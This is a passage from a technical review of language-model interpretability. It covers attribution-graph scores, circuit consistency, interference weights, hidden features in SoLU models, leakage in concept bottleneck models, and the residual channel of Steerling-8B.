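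The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of input that does not come from error nodes, and it averages these shares with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score looks at whole paths. If $I_i$ is the influence of node $i$ on the output, the score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} I_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} I_i + \sum_{i \in \text{errors}} I_i}$$

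This is the share of influence that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from latent A, latent A gets 80% from latent B, and latent B gets 80% from a word in the prompt. Error nodes supply the other 20% each time. Completeness is 0.80 because 80% of each node's input comes from non-error nodes. But only $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.51. The replacement score falls further below completeness as the chain gets longer.

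This helps to explain the difference between the two kinds of transcoder. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two diagrams explained individual nodes about equally well. If every step lost the same share, the replacement scores would imply paths of about 2.2 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 4 for the per-layer one. On a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7. The cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score therefore seems to come mostly from shorter paths.

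Shorter paths are easier to read, but the original model may not use them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer diagram contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into latents at layer 1. Copenhagen and Denmark latents also reinforced each other over several layers in the per-layer diagram. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model also does this, the cross-layer diagram is unfaithful, and no error node would reveal it.

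Dictionary quality is measured separately from these scores. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 30 million latents, an average L0 of 235 and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for the 18-layer model had an L0 of 88 and an error of about 11.5%. Neither error can be converted into a replacement score, because the score depends on how much influence the missing part has.

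In a joint replication by researchers from several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders with a skip connection had lower reconstruction errors on GPT-2 than ordinary ones but no better replacement scores. This may be because the skip connection passed on errors from earlier layers. Training the transcoders further to preserve the model's output made the output match more closely but did not raise the replacement score either.

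A full diagram can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so people rarely look at one. Ameisen and colleagues prune the diagram to its most influential nodes and count the removed ones as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Much of the unexplained part in the smaller diagrams therefore consists of latents that could have been labelled but were removed to make the diagram readable.

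Error nodes can also be the main obstacle to tracing a circuit. In one example, a user partly disguised a request for malware by scrambling letters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Ameisen and colleagues could see latents related to refusal, but they could not trace what had activated them because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This did not surprise them, since the prompt was unlike the transcoder's usual training text. Lindsey and colleagues likewise report that in many cases error nodes are too common for them to trace the important circuits.

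Even a diagram with few error nodes may poorly predict the effects of interventions, especially many layers later. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed a latent in the original model and in the version the diagram describes, which holds the error nodes and attention patterns fixed. After one layer, the changes in the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the changes.

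### Attention patterns that neither score counts

Both scores can be high even when the diagram omits the most interesting step. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a head's attention pattern sets how much each position takes from each earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues record these patterns when they run the original model, then treat them as constants. This makes the arrows between latents linear, so they can add up the effects, but the diagram cannot show why a head attended to the positions it did.

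In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text in which the narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally. The text later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The well-known explanation is that a head finds the word that followed an earlier "Aunt" and copies it. The diagram shows arrows from the first "Sally" to the prediction but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is why the head copied "Sally".

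This omission does not lower either score. The arrow from "Sally" starts at a word in the prompt and passes through no error node, so it counts as fully explained in both scores. The attention pattern affects only the arrow's size and is not a node, so neither score reflects that the pattern's own causes are missing. A diagram made entirely of such arrows would score 1 on both.

The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The diagram attributed the answer "B" mainly to a latent that is active on text following "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three latents that seemed to mark the correct option, and their interventions showed that these latents were important. Lindsey and colleagues mention a proposed extension of the method to attention computations.

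### Circuits that change from one prompt to the next

A diagram for one prompt may also show little about how the model performs the task in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked units by estimated effect and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The circuit for the whole task contained the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

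They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks), for individual neurons and, in Gemma 2 2B, for SAE latents. On average, the task's circuit covered 17.3% of an example's circuit for latents and 9.4% for neurons. For components, it covered at least 91% on every task. Addition accounted for most of the difference between latents and neurons. Li and Subramani also tried dictionaries four times as wide on three tasks, but this did not make the latent circuits more consistent.

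Components were consistent because different tasks used largely the same ones. Removing a task's own component circuit did no more damage to that task than removing another task's circuit. With latents, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an additional 28.3% of its original value, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The latent circuits were therefore about as specific to their tasks as the neuron circuits, and they were only slightly more consistent.

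In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when Li and Subramani removed the 256 latents shared across the task's examples. But when they removed each example's own top latents, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name differ from one example to the next.

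These experiments used an SAE after each of the model's 26 layers and kept every error $e$ at its value from the undisturbed run. On the task prompts, the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.06 at layer 0 but reached 0.53 at layer 22. So when Li and Subramani removed latents from an earlier layer, the error node at layer 22 still supplied its original values, which contained more than half the variance there. If those values carried information about the answer, the test would make the removed latents look less important than they are.

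It is hard to tell how strong this bias was. Neuron circuits need no error nodes and gave similar results, which suggests that the bias did not determine the outcome of the main comparison. But it does affect how to interpret circuit sizes. The average latent circuit had 226 latents, about a tenth as many as the 2,242 neurons in the average neuron circuit. The latent count leaves out the 26 error vectors at every token, which the experiments never removed. SAE circuits may therefore be small partly because they rely on unlabelled activity that the count excludes.

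A circuit depends on the attribution method as well as the choice of units. Li and Subramani ranked components with two standard attribution methods, and the two circuits for the same task shared on average only 23% of their combined components. Circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Connections left over from superposition

Researchers can instead describe a computation once for all prompts by examining the weights between latents. The virtual weight between two latents measures how strongly the first would directly affect the second. It is the dot product of the direction that the first latent writes to the residual stream and the direction that the second reads from it.

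These weights would be hard to read even if the features were perfect. Suppose one latent writes along $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated latent reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their virtual weight is 0.6, even if the two are never active on the same text. Directions overlap in superposition, so many unrelated features are connected this way. Interference weights are connections of this kind that do nothing useful. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest positive virtual weights, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

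Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured which virtual weights matter. Their one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, text positions, latents and outputs. These virtual weights numbered about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

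They scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, regardless of whether they get better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to output token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. A large weight has little effect if the token it promotes is never plausible when the source is active. With $s = 1$, for example, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000002. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 30% scores 0.105, about 50,000 times as much.

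A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when researchers remove that weight. Helpfulness is negative for a harmful weight, because removing it improves the predictions. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as those that are harmful or irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

Turner and colleagues found a clear example of a large weight that doesn't help prediction. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model should predict "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions". In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When they sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second place. An imperfect dictionary cannot have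 caused this, because the path runs directly from input tokens to output tokens and involves no latents.

Weight size was sometimes a good guide. One latent for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but effectiveness did not separate helpful weights from harmful ones in the middle of the range. Telling them apart there requires the helpfulness score, which takes a lot of computation even for this tiny model.

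Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm from harmful weights was only about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones. In this model, then, interference makes the weights much harder to read but does not seem to hurt performance much.

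But the remaining weights were still too many to read. Nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all virtual weights would account for 90% of the total benefit. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better scoring method would not shrink this number much, and that a sparse description would need different units, such as ones that group tokens by language or part of speech. Another approach is to train a model with few connections, although this makes the model somewhat less capable.

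Even this inventory has an error node, because the transcoder does not reproduce the MLP block exactly. Turner and colleagues add the transcoder's error back to the output at every token. They cannot attribute this error to any virtual weight, and neither score covers it.

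## A language model whose activation function hid some features

Dictionaries and transcoders leave an error because they only approximate a trained model. Researchers can avoid this error by training a model whose own neurons are readable. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried this by changing the activation function in the MLP blocks. They trained language models with and without the change, which made this one of the first direct comparisons between constrained and ordinary language models. The change made more neurons easy to interpret, but the team also found signs that other features had moved into small activations, where researchers rarely look.

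### How SoLU favours single neurons

The ordinary models used GeLU, a common activation function that multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1. This number depends only on the neuron's own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes it depend on the whole layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

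The softmax values add up to 1, so a neuron can only get a larger share if others get less. The exponentials give most of the total to the largest inputs. For example, SoLU turns the inputs $(4, 1, 4, 1)$ into about $(1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02)$.

Suppose a layer of four neurons represents a feature with a vector of length 4. If the feature uses one neuron, the input is $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and SoLU preserves 95% of its length. If the feature uses two neurons equally, the input is about $(2.8, 2.8, 0, 0)$ and SoLU preserves only 47%. A model therefore loses less of an important feature by giving it its own neuron. SoLU also shrinks weak features that have their own neuron, preserving only 48% of the length of $(1, 0, 0, 0)$.

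### What SoLU cost and how a LayerNorm removed the cost

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues think such a drop is to be expected if models benefit from superposition and SoLU discourages it.

They then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. A LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. With this addition, SoLU models of every size, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. In most cases the loss, which ranged from 1.6 to 3, differed by at most about 0.01. Results on standard tests were also similar overall,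 although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia.

The team had added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later came to believe that at least part of the improvement occurred because the LayerNorm let superposition back in through small activations. They interpreted neurons from their activations before the LayerNorm, but the rest of the model receives only the values after it.

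### Blinded ratings of 660 neurons

Some of the authors rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and typically read 20 passages on which it was highly active. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

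| Model size | SoLU with LayerNorm | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 60% | about 35% |
| 64 layers | 42% | 33% |

Raters judged 240 neurons of each kind across the first four model sizes, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 25 percentage points. They judged only 60 of each kind in the 64-layer model, where the gap of 9 points is about the size of the standard error. The ratings are therefore not enough to establish that SoLU helped in the largest model. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which raters cannot recognise in two minutes, or that SoLU may work less well in deep models.

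The extra LayerNorm may also have contributed to the higher ratings. The raters also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had this LayerNorm but not SoLU, and its score was about halfway between those of the other two models. This is a rough estimate because the sample was so small.

One rater found a larger difference than the other two, about 20% against 60% rather than 40% against 60%. When the team discussed this afterwards, that rater seemed less willing to ignore small activations, which would favour SoLU because it shrinks small activations before the raters see them.

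Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper that a neuron's strongest examples show only whether it responds to one concept when it is highly active. They had hoped this would be a good guide to whether the neuron is monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations. SoLU models are designed this way, so the ratings covered the range of activations where SoLU should help most.

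The readable neurons were still useful. In a one-layer model, the team found a neuron that was active on base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Neurons in such a model affect the output directly, so the team could check the label against the neuron's output weights. As expected, the neuron made random-looking strings of mixed-case letters more likely and common English words less likely. In larger SoLU models, the team found separate early neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, whereas they had made almost no progress with early MLP neurons in ordinary models.

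### How a suppressed feature returns at full strength

Before its learned scale and shift, a LayerNorm gives nearly every vector the same length, which is the square root of its number of entries. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe this as discarding the part of the vector that is equal in all entries and rescaling the rest. For a layer of four neurons, the length is 2:

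| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The first input represents a feature with its own neuron, and the second represents a weaker feature that uses two neurons. After SoLU, the first vector is about seven times as long as the second, but the LayerNorm then makes them equally long, so the feature that SoLU suppressed reaches the rest of the model at full strength. The LayerNorm erases the third input's feature because it activates all neurons equally.

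The LayerNorm also cancels the denominator of the softmax, which divides every entry by the same number:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{x\,e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

The rest of the model would therefore receive the same values if each neuron multiplied its input by the exponential of that input. Dividing by the softmax denominator changes only the values before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the raters saw.

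The exponential still matters. Multiplying each input by its exponential turns 4 and 1 into about 218 and 2.7, so a strong neuron makes weak ones hard to detect. Changing the input from $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ to $(4, 0, 1, 1)$ adds a feature in the last two neurons, but it changes each entry after the LayerNorm by no more than 0.02. Without the strong first neuron, the same feature would produce $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$.

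Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present. The other features have a large effect only when no feature with its own neuron is active, in which case the LayerNorm amplifies them.

### One neuron before and after the LayerNorm

To look for the second tier, the team collected text examples at many activation levels, not just the highest, and compared them before and after the LayerNorm. After the LayerNorm, many neurons that had seemed interpretable activated on much more unrelated text, especially at low activation levels.

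One author examined this more closely for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. He knew which side of the LayerNorm each example came from, and the paper acknowledges that this informal test could be biased, but the team thought the effect was too striking not to be real.

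The small example above shows how this can happen. The first neuron's activation for $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ is 10% of its activation for $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ before the LayerNorm and 58% after it. A researcher who sorts texts by activation would therefore rank the text with $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ much higher after the LayerNorm.

But a LayerNorm amplifies noise as readily as hidden features. It also gives values of −0.6 to the three neurons that were silent in the first row of the table. Some unrelated activity would therefore appear after the LayerNorm even if the model had hidden nothing useful. The 16-layer model with a LayerNorm but no SoLU would have been a natural control. The test also did not measure whether removing the unrelated activity made predictions worse. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the hidden features are essential to the model's performance, but their main evidence is that performance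 recovered when they added the LayerNorm.

### Other explanations for the recovery

The LayerNorm may have helped simply by making the model easier to train, as the team originally intended. In a wide layer, SoLU can produce outputs of very different sizes. For example, if half of 3,072 neurons have an input of 1 and the rest have an input of 0, SoLU shrinks the vector's length from 39 to about 0.02. But if one neuron has an input of 12 and the rest have an input of 0, the length only falls from 12 to 11.8. A LayerNorm removes this difference in size before the outputs reach later layers.

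This explanation partly overlaps with the idea of hidden features, because correcting the scale of a faint vector also restores any feature it contains. Removing the LayerNorm after training could separate the two effects. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports removing every LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them, which raised the loss of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, by only 0.03. Those were ordinary LayerNorms, not extra ones after an activation function. If the same procedure worked on a SoLU model and its small activations stayed unimportant, the LayerNorm would have been mainly an aid to training. If the original performance penalty returned, the model probably needed the rescaling to use its hidden features.

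The position of a LayerNorm can also affect how readable neurons are for other reasons. In the OPT family of language models, the 350-million-parameter model applies LayerNorm after its attention and MLP blocks, while the others apply it before. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this model has no dead neurons and lacks the sparse activations of the others. This comparison does not show that the LayerNorm's position causes the difference, but it is another reason to compare SoLU models with ordinary models that have the same LayerNorms.

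The recovery also does not prove that the hidden features were in superposition. Elhage and colleagues called it the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons. But Bricken and colleagues later found that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so the LayerNorm might have restored some neurons' weak responses to additional concepts rather than features spread across many neurons. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations would miss both the weak responses and the spread-out features.

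### Later measurements on SoLU models

Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues directly tested the hidden-feature hypothesis in a one-layer SoLU model during a short research competition. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023), they looked for neurons that were only weakly active before the LayerNorm but strongly affected the loss when removed after it. They found no distinct group of such neurons.

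This is weak evidence against hidden features, because a feature that uses a hundred neurons may have only about a hundredth of its effect through each one. Bagiński and colleagues also looked for positions in the text where the MLP block mattered but no single neuron stood out, and found that the LayerNorm did not amplify these positions more than others. But they measured amplification as the ratio of average activations before and after the LayerNorm. A LayerNorm subtracts the average, so this ratio is a poor measure of how much it rescales a vector. They concluded that the question was unresolved and warned that they had not carefully checked their results.

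Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared SoLU and GeLU models by joining the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another and training only a linear map between them. The loss was higher when SoLU layers fed into GeLU layers than the other way round, at every layer they tried in three-layer and four-layer models. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. If so, models with similar overall performance can still differ in what their layers represent.

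Another possible explanation is that the later layers of SoLU models are easier to connect to. Joining two copies of a SoLU model gave better results than joining two copies of a GeLU model, even though a perfect linear map would have caused no loss in either case. The experiment measured the residual stream, so it also cannot locate features hidden in the MLP neurons.

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used a program to describe every neuron in a six-layer SoLU model. For each neuron, the program found the words and contexts that activated it in ten passages, then predicted where it would be highly active in ten others. The average F1 score of these predictions fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons in later layers behaving in more complex ways, which ten passages do not fully capture.

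They did not test an ordinary model for comparison. All 20 passages came from the neuron's strongest examples, so the scores provide little evidence about weak activations. But even among strong activations, they found a neuron that responded to three unrelated phrases in Dutch, English and Swedish.

### Measuring small activations together

Bricken and colleagues changed their rating method to avoid relying on the strongest examples. They divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum, and the rater scored examples from across the intervals. This method could reveal unrelated concepts at low activation levels in a SoLU model, but only if researchers applied it after the LayerNorm. Before the LayerNorm, SoLU may have made the relevant activations too small to notice.

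Ratings would still not show whether the model uses these weak activations. To test this, researchers could remove all of them in a layer at once, after the LayerNorm, and measure the increase in loss. They would need to hold the LayerNorm's scale fixed, because recomputing it could amplify the remaining activations, a problem that also arises when pruning a model down to a circuit. They could then repeat the test in a model with the same LayerNorm but no SoLU. A larger increase in the SoLU model would suggest that SoLU had moved useful computation into activations that the original raters did not examine.

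In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that interpretability research often puts more care into testing whether people can understand an explanation than into testing whether it is faithful to the model. The SoLU ratings have this weakness, since a neuron could pass based on its clearest examples. The recovered performance was a reason to look further. When a constraint makes a model worse and a small addition restores its performance without making the neurons less readable, the values changed by the addition are a good place to look for missing features.

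## Models with named concepts and a separate leftover channel

Training could put any feature in any neuron of the SoLU models, and raters tried to work out afterwards what each neuron stood for. Researchers can instead choose the concepts first and train a model to predict through them. Anything the concepts miss can go into a separate channel, whose share of the output is easy to calculate. But a concept's value can carry information beyond what its name describes, and this calculation counts all of that information toward the named concept.

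### How a concept bottleneck works

In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder gives each human-named concept a value, and a head predicts the answer from those values alone. In one common test, the model estimates 112 traits from a photograph of a bird and uses them to choose among 200 species. A person who notices a wrong value can correct it and run the head again, which researchers call an intervention.

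Researchers often train both parts together on a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much correct concepts matter compared with correct answers. The labels say only whether a concept is present, but most models pass on a "soft" value between 0 and 1, which people usually read as the model's confidence. The task loss rewards the encoder for putting any useful information into that number. Researchers call this leakage.

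### A fever score that also encodes a rash

Suppose a model must flag patients who have at least two of three symptoms: fever, cough and rash. Each symptom is independent and affects half of the patients. The model has named concepts for fever and cough but none for rash. Its cough value is always exactly 1 or 0, while its fever value takes four levels:

| Patient has | Fever value |
|---|---|
| Fever and rash | 0.9 |
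| Fever, no rash | 0.8 |
| Rash, no fever | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

The fever concept is 100% accurate when values above 0.5 count as "fever". But the head can classify every patient correctly by flagging those whose fever value plus 0.7 times their cough value exceeds 0.85. If the fever and cough values were only yes or no, no rule could be right more than 75% of the time, because the rash determines the correct answer whenever a patient has just one of those two symptoms.

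An intervention can now turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A patient with only a fever has a value of 0.8, and the model correctly does not flag them. If a doctor confirms the fever and sets the value to 1, the model wrongly flags the patient.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found this kind of leakage in a trained model. The task had the same structure, with three independent concepts, two of which were named in the model. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Two yes-or-no values allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. When they added an unlabelled value to hold the missing concept, it did not reliably capture that concept, and the named values still leaked.

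Leakage can occur even when the encoder is trained without the task. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that included neither digit. They then trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using the encoder's two values. The head was right 69% of the time, although the concepts should have given only 50% because neither digit appeared. The encoder's values still varied slightly with the shape of each digit, and the head learned to use that variation.

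Rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes much of this information. In a similar test with uninformative concepts, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy with soft values and about 50% with rounded ones. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of rounded concepts can still carry unintended information, because their combined pattern of zeros and ones describes the input in some detail.

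### Scores for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two impurity scores in 2023. For the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), researchers train small networks to predict each true concept $j$ from the model's value for each concept $i$, and record the AUCs in a matrix $\pi(\hat c, c)$. They build a second matrix, $\pi(c, c)$, by predicting from the true concepts instead, since some concepts naturally occur together. For $k$ concepts, the score is

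$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\|\pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c, c)\big\|_F$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The Niche Impurity Score does something similar for groups of values, and asks whether they jointly predict a concept outside the group.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, argue that leakage is better measured with mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much the model's value $\hat c_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ each reveal about the answer $y$:

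$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures what the soft values of all the concepts together reveal about the answer beyond what the yes-or-no values do.

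Parisini and colleagues also use an intervention score. They replace all of the model's concept values with the true ones and compare its accuracy with that of a head trained on true concepts from the start.

These measures disagree about the fever model:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| CTL for fever | 0.31 |
| Extra information in all soft values together | 0.5 bits |
| ICL | 0 |
| OIS | 0 |
| Intervention score | 0 |

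ICL and OIS are zero because they measure only information about other named concepts, and rash is not one of them. The intervention score is zero because the model is right 75% of the time when given true values, which is the best any head could do with them. Parisini and colleagues warn that good performance under intervention does not rule out leakage, although poor performance is a sure sign of it.

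In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, two models for an image task both had perfect concept and task accuracy. With the true concepts filled in, one lost no accuracy, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than a head trained on the true concepts. CTL and ICL distinguished the two models. Both scores were also close to zero in models built so that they cannot leak, whereas OIS was not. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always higher than OIS's. ICL's correlation was higher than OIS's on only five of the eight, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores beat OIS throughout. They were comparing their own measures with a rival, and the intervention score they used as a yardstick can miss leakage.

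They also removed some of the named concepts to see what causes leakage, and models with an incomplete set leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is a problem for language models, since nobody can list every concept that matters for predicting text. One remedy is to add an unsupervised channel for the missing information, but Parisini and colleagues caution that the model may then rely on that channel and bypass the concepts.

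### Steerling-8B's three channels

The company Guide Labs built such a channel into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64, whereas most language models write one token at a time.

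Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how the model splits its final hidden state $h$, the activation vector from which it predicts a token, into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 supervised concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets". An automated pipeline chose these concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. The second, $\hat u$, is a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels during training. The third, $\varepsilon$, is a residual that contains whatever the other two miss.

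The output layer is linear, so the logit of each token $t$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_t = \hat k^\top W_t + \hat u^\top W_t + \varepsilon^\top W_t$$

where $W_t$ is the output direction for that token. Researchers can break the first two terms down further into one number per concept. In its final version, the model uses at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts per token.

The sum is exact because the model defines $\varepsilon$ as $h - \hat k - \hat u$, so it would be exact even if the concepts were useless. Error nodes make circuit diagrams exact in the same way. With the residual included, the output layer receives $h$ unchanged, although an earlier post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, says that the concept module removes the direct path from the hidden state to the output. An edit to a concept works only if the residual keeps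 its old value, since a recalculated residual would cancel the edit.

Steerling-8B is trained differently from an ordinary model with a dictionary added afterwards. One loss trains the model to detect the labelled concepts. Another trains the discovered concepts to rebuild what the labelled ones leave out, so they work much like the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and the residual is like its reconstruction error. Guide Labs also zeroes the residual at random during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

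### What "over 84%" counts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model in February, says that over 84% of token-level contribution comes from the concept module. The June paper gives 85.1% after the main training run and 87.6% after a further run on 150 billion tokens. The company defines this share for each predicted token as

$$\frac{|\hat k^\top W_t| + |\hat u^\top W_t|}{|\hat k^\top W_t| + |\hat u^\top W_t| + |\varepsilon^\top W_t|}$$

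and averages it over text that the model did not see in training.

The numerator adds supervised and discovered concepts together, so a model could score 87.6% with most of its signal in concepts that nobody named in advance. In a test on smaller models, Guide Labs changed only how the discovered concepts' directions were stored, and the share fell from about 90% to about 80% with no loss of capability. For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs chose the more compact storage, which confines all 101,196 directions to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions.

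The concept share can also be high when the residual determines the prediction. Suppose a model is choosing between "yes" and "no". The supervised concepts add 8 to both logits, the discovered concepts add nothing, and the residual adds 1 to "yes" and subtracts 1 from "no". The concept share is 8/9, or 89%, for either token. But probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the residual alone makes "yes" about seven times as likely as "no". Because the share is computed from absolute values, it can also be high when the supervised and discovered concepts cancel out. If supervised concepts add 10 to a logit, discovered concepts subtract 10 and the residual adds 2, the concept share is 91%.

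Guide Labs found that the named concepts' share rises with training compute, which suggests that larger models might need the residual less. It used small models to forecast a share of 91.9% for Steerling-8B, but measured 87.6%. The residual's share was therefore about 50% larger than predicted, although the company considers the forecast a close match.

### Removing the residual

Removing the residual is a better test because it would expose cases like the "yes" or "no" example if they were common. Guide Labs reports in its announcement that dropping the residual "has only a small effect" on several standard benchmarks. The company concludes that the model's predictions depend largely on concepts, so editing those concepts should change its behavior.

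The test is fairer than many ablations because training had already exposed the model to the residual's absence. If the residual regularly determined the model's answers on these benchmarks, the scores should have dropped sharply. The company's conclusion is reasonable as a claim about typical benchmark questions.

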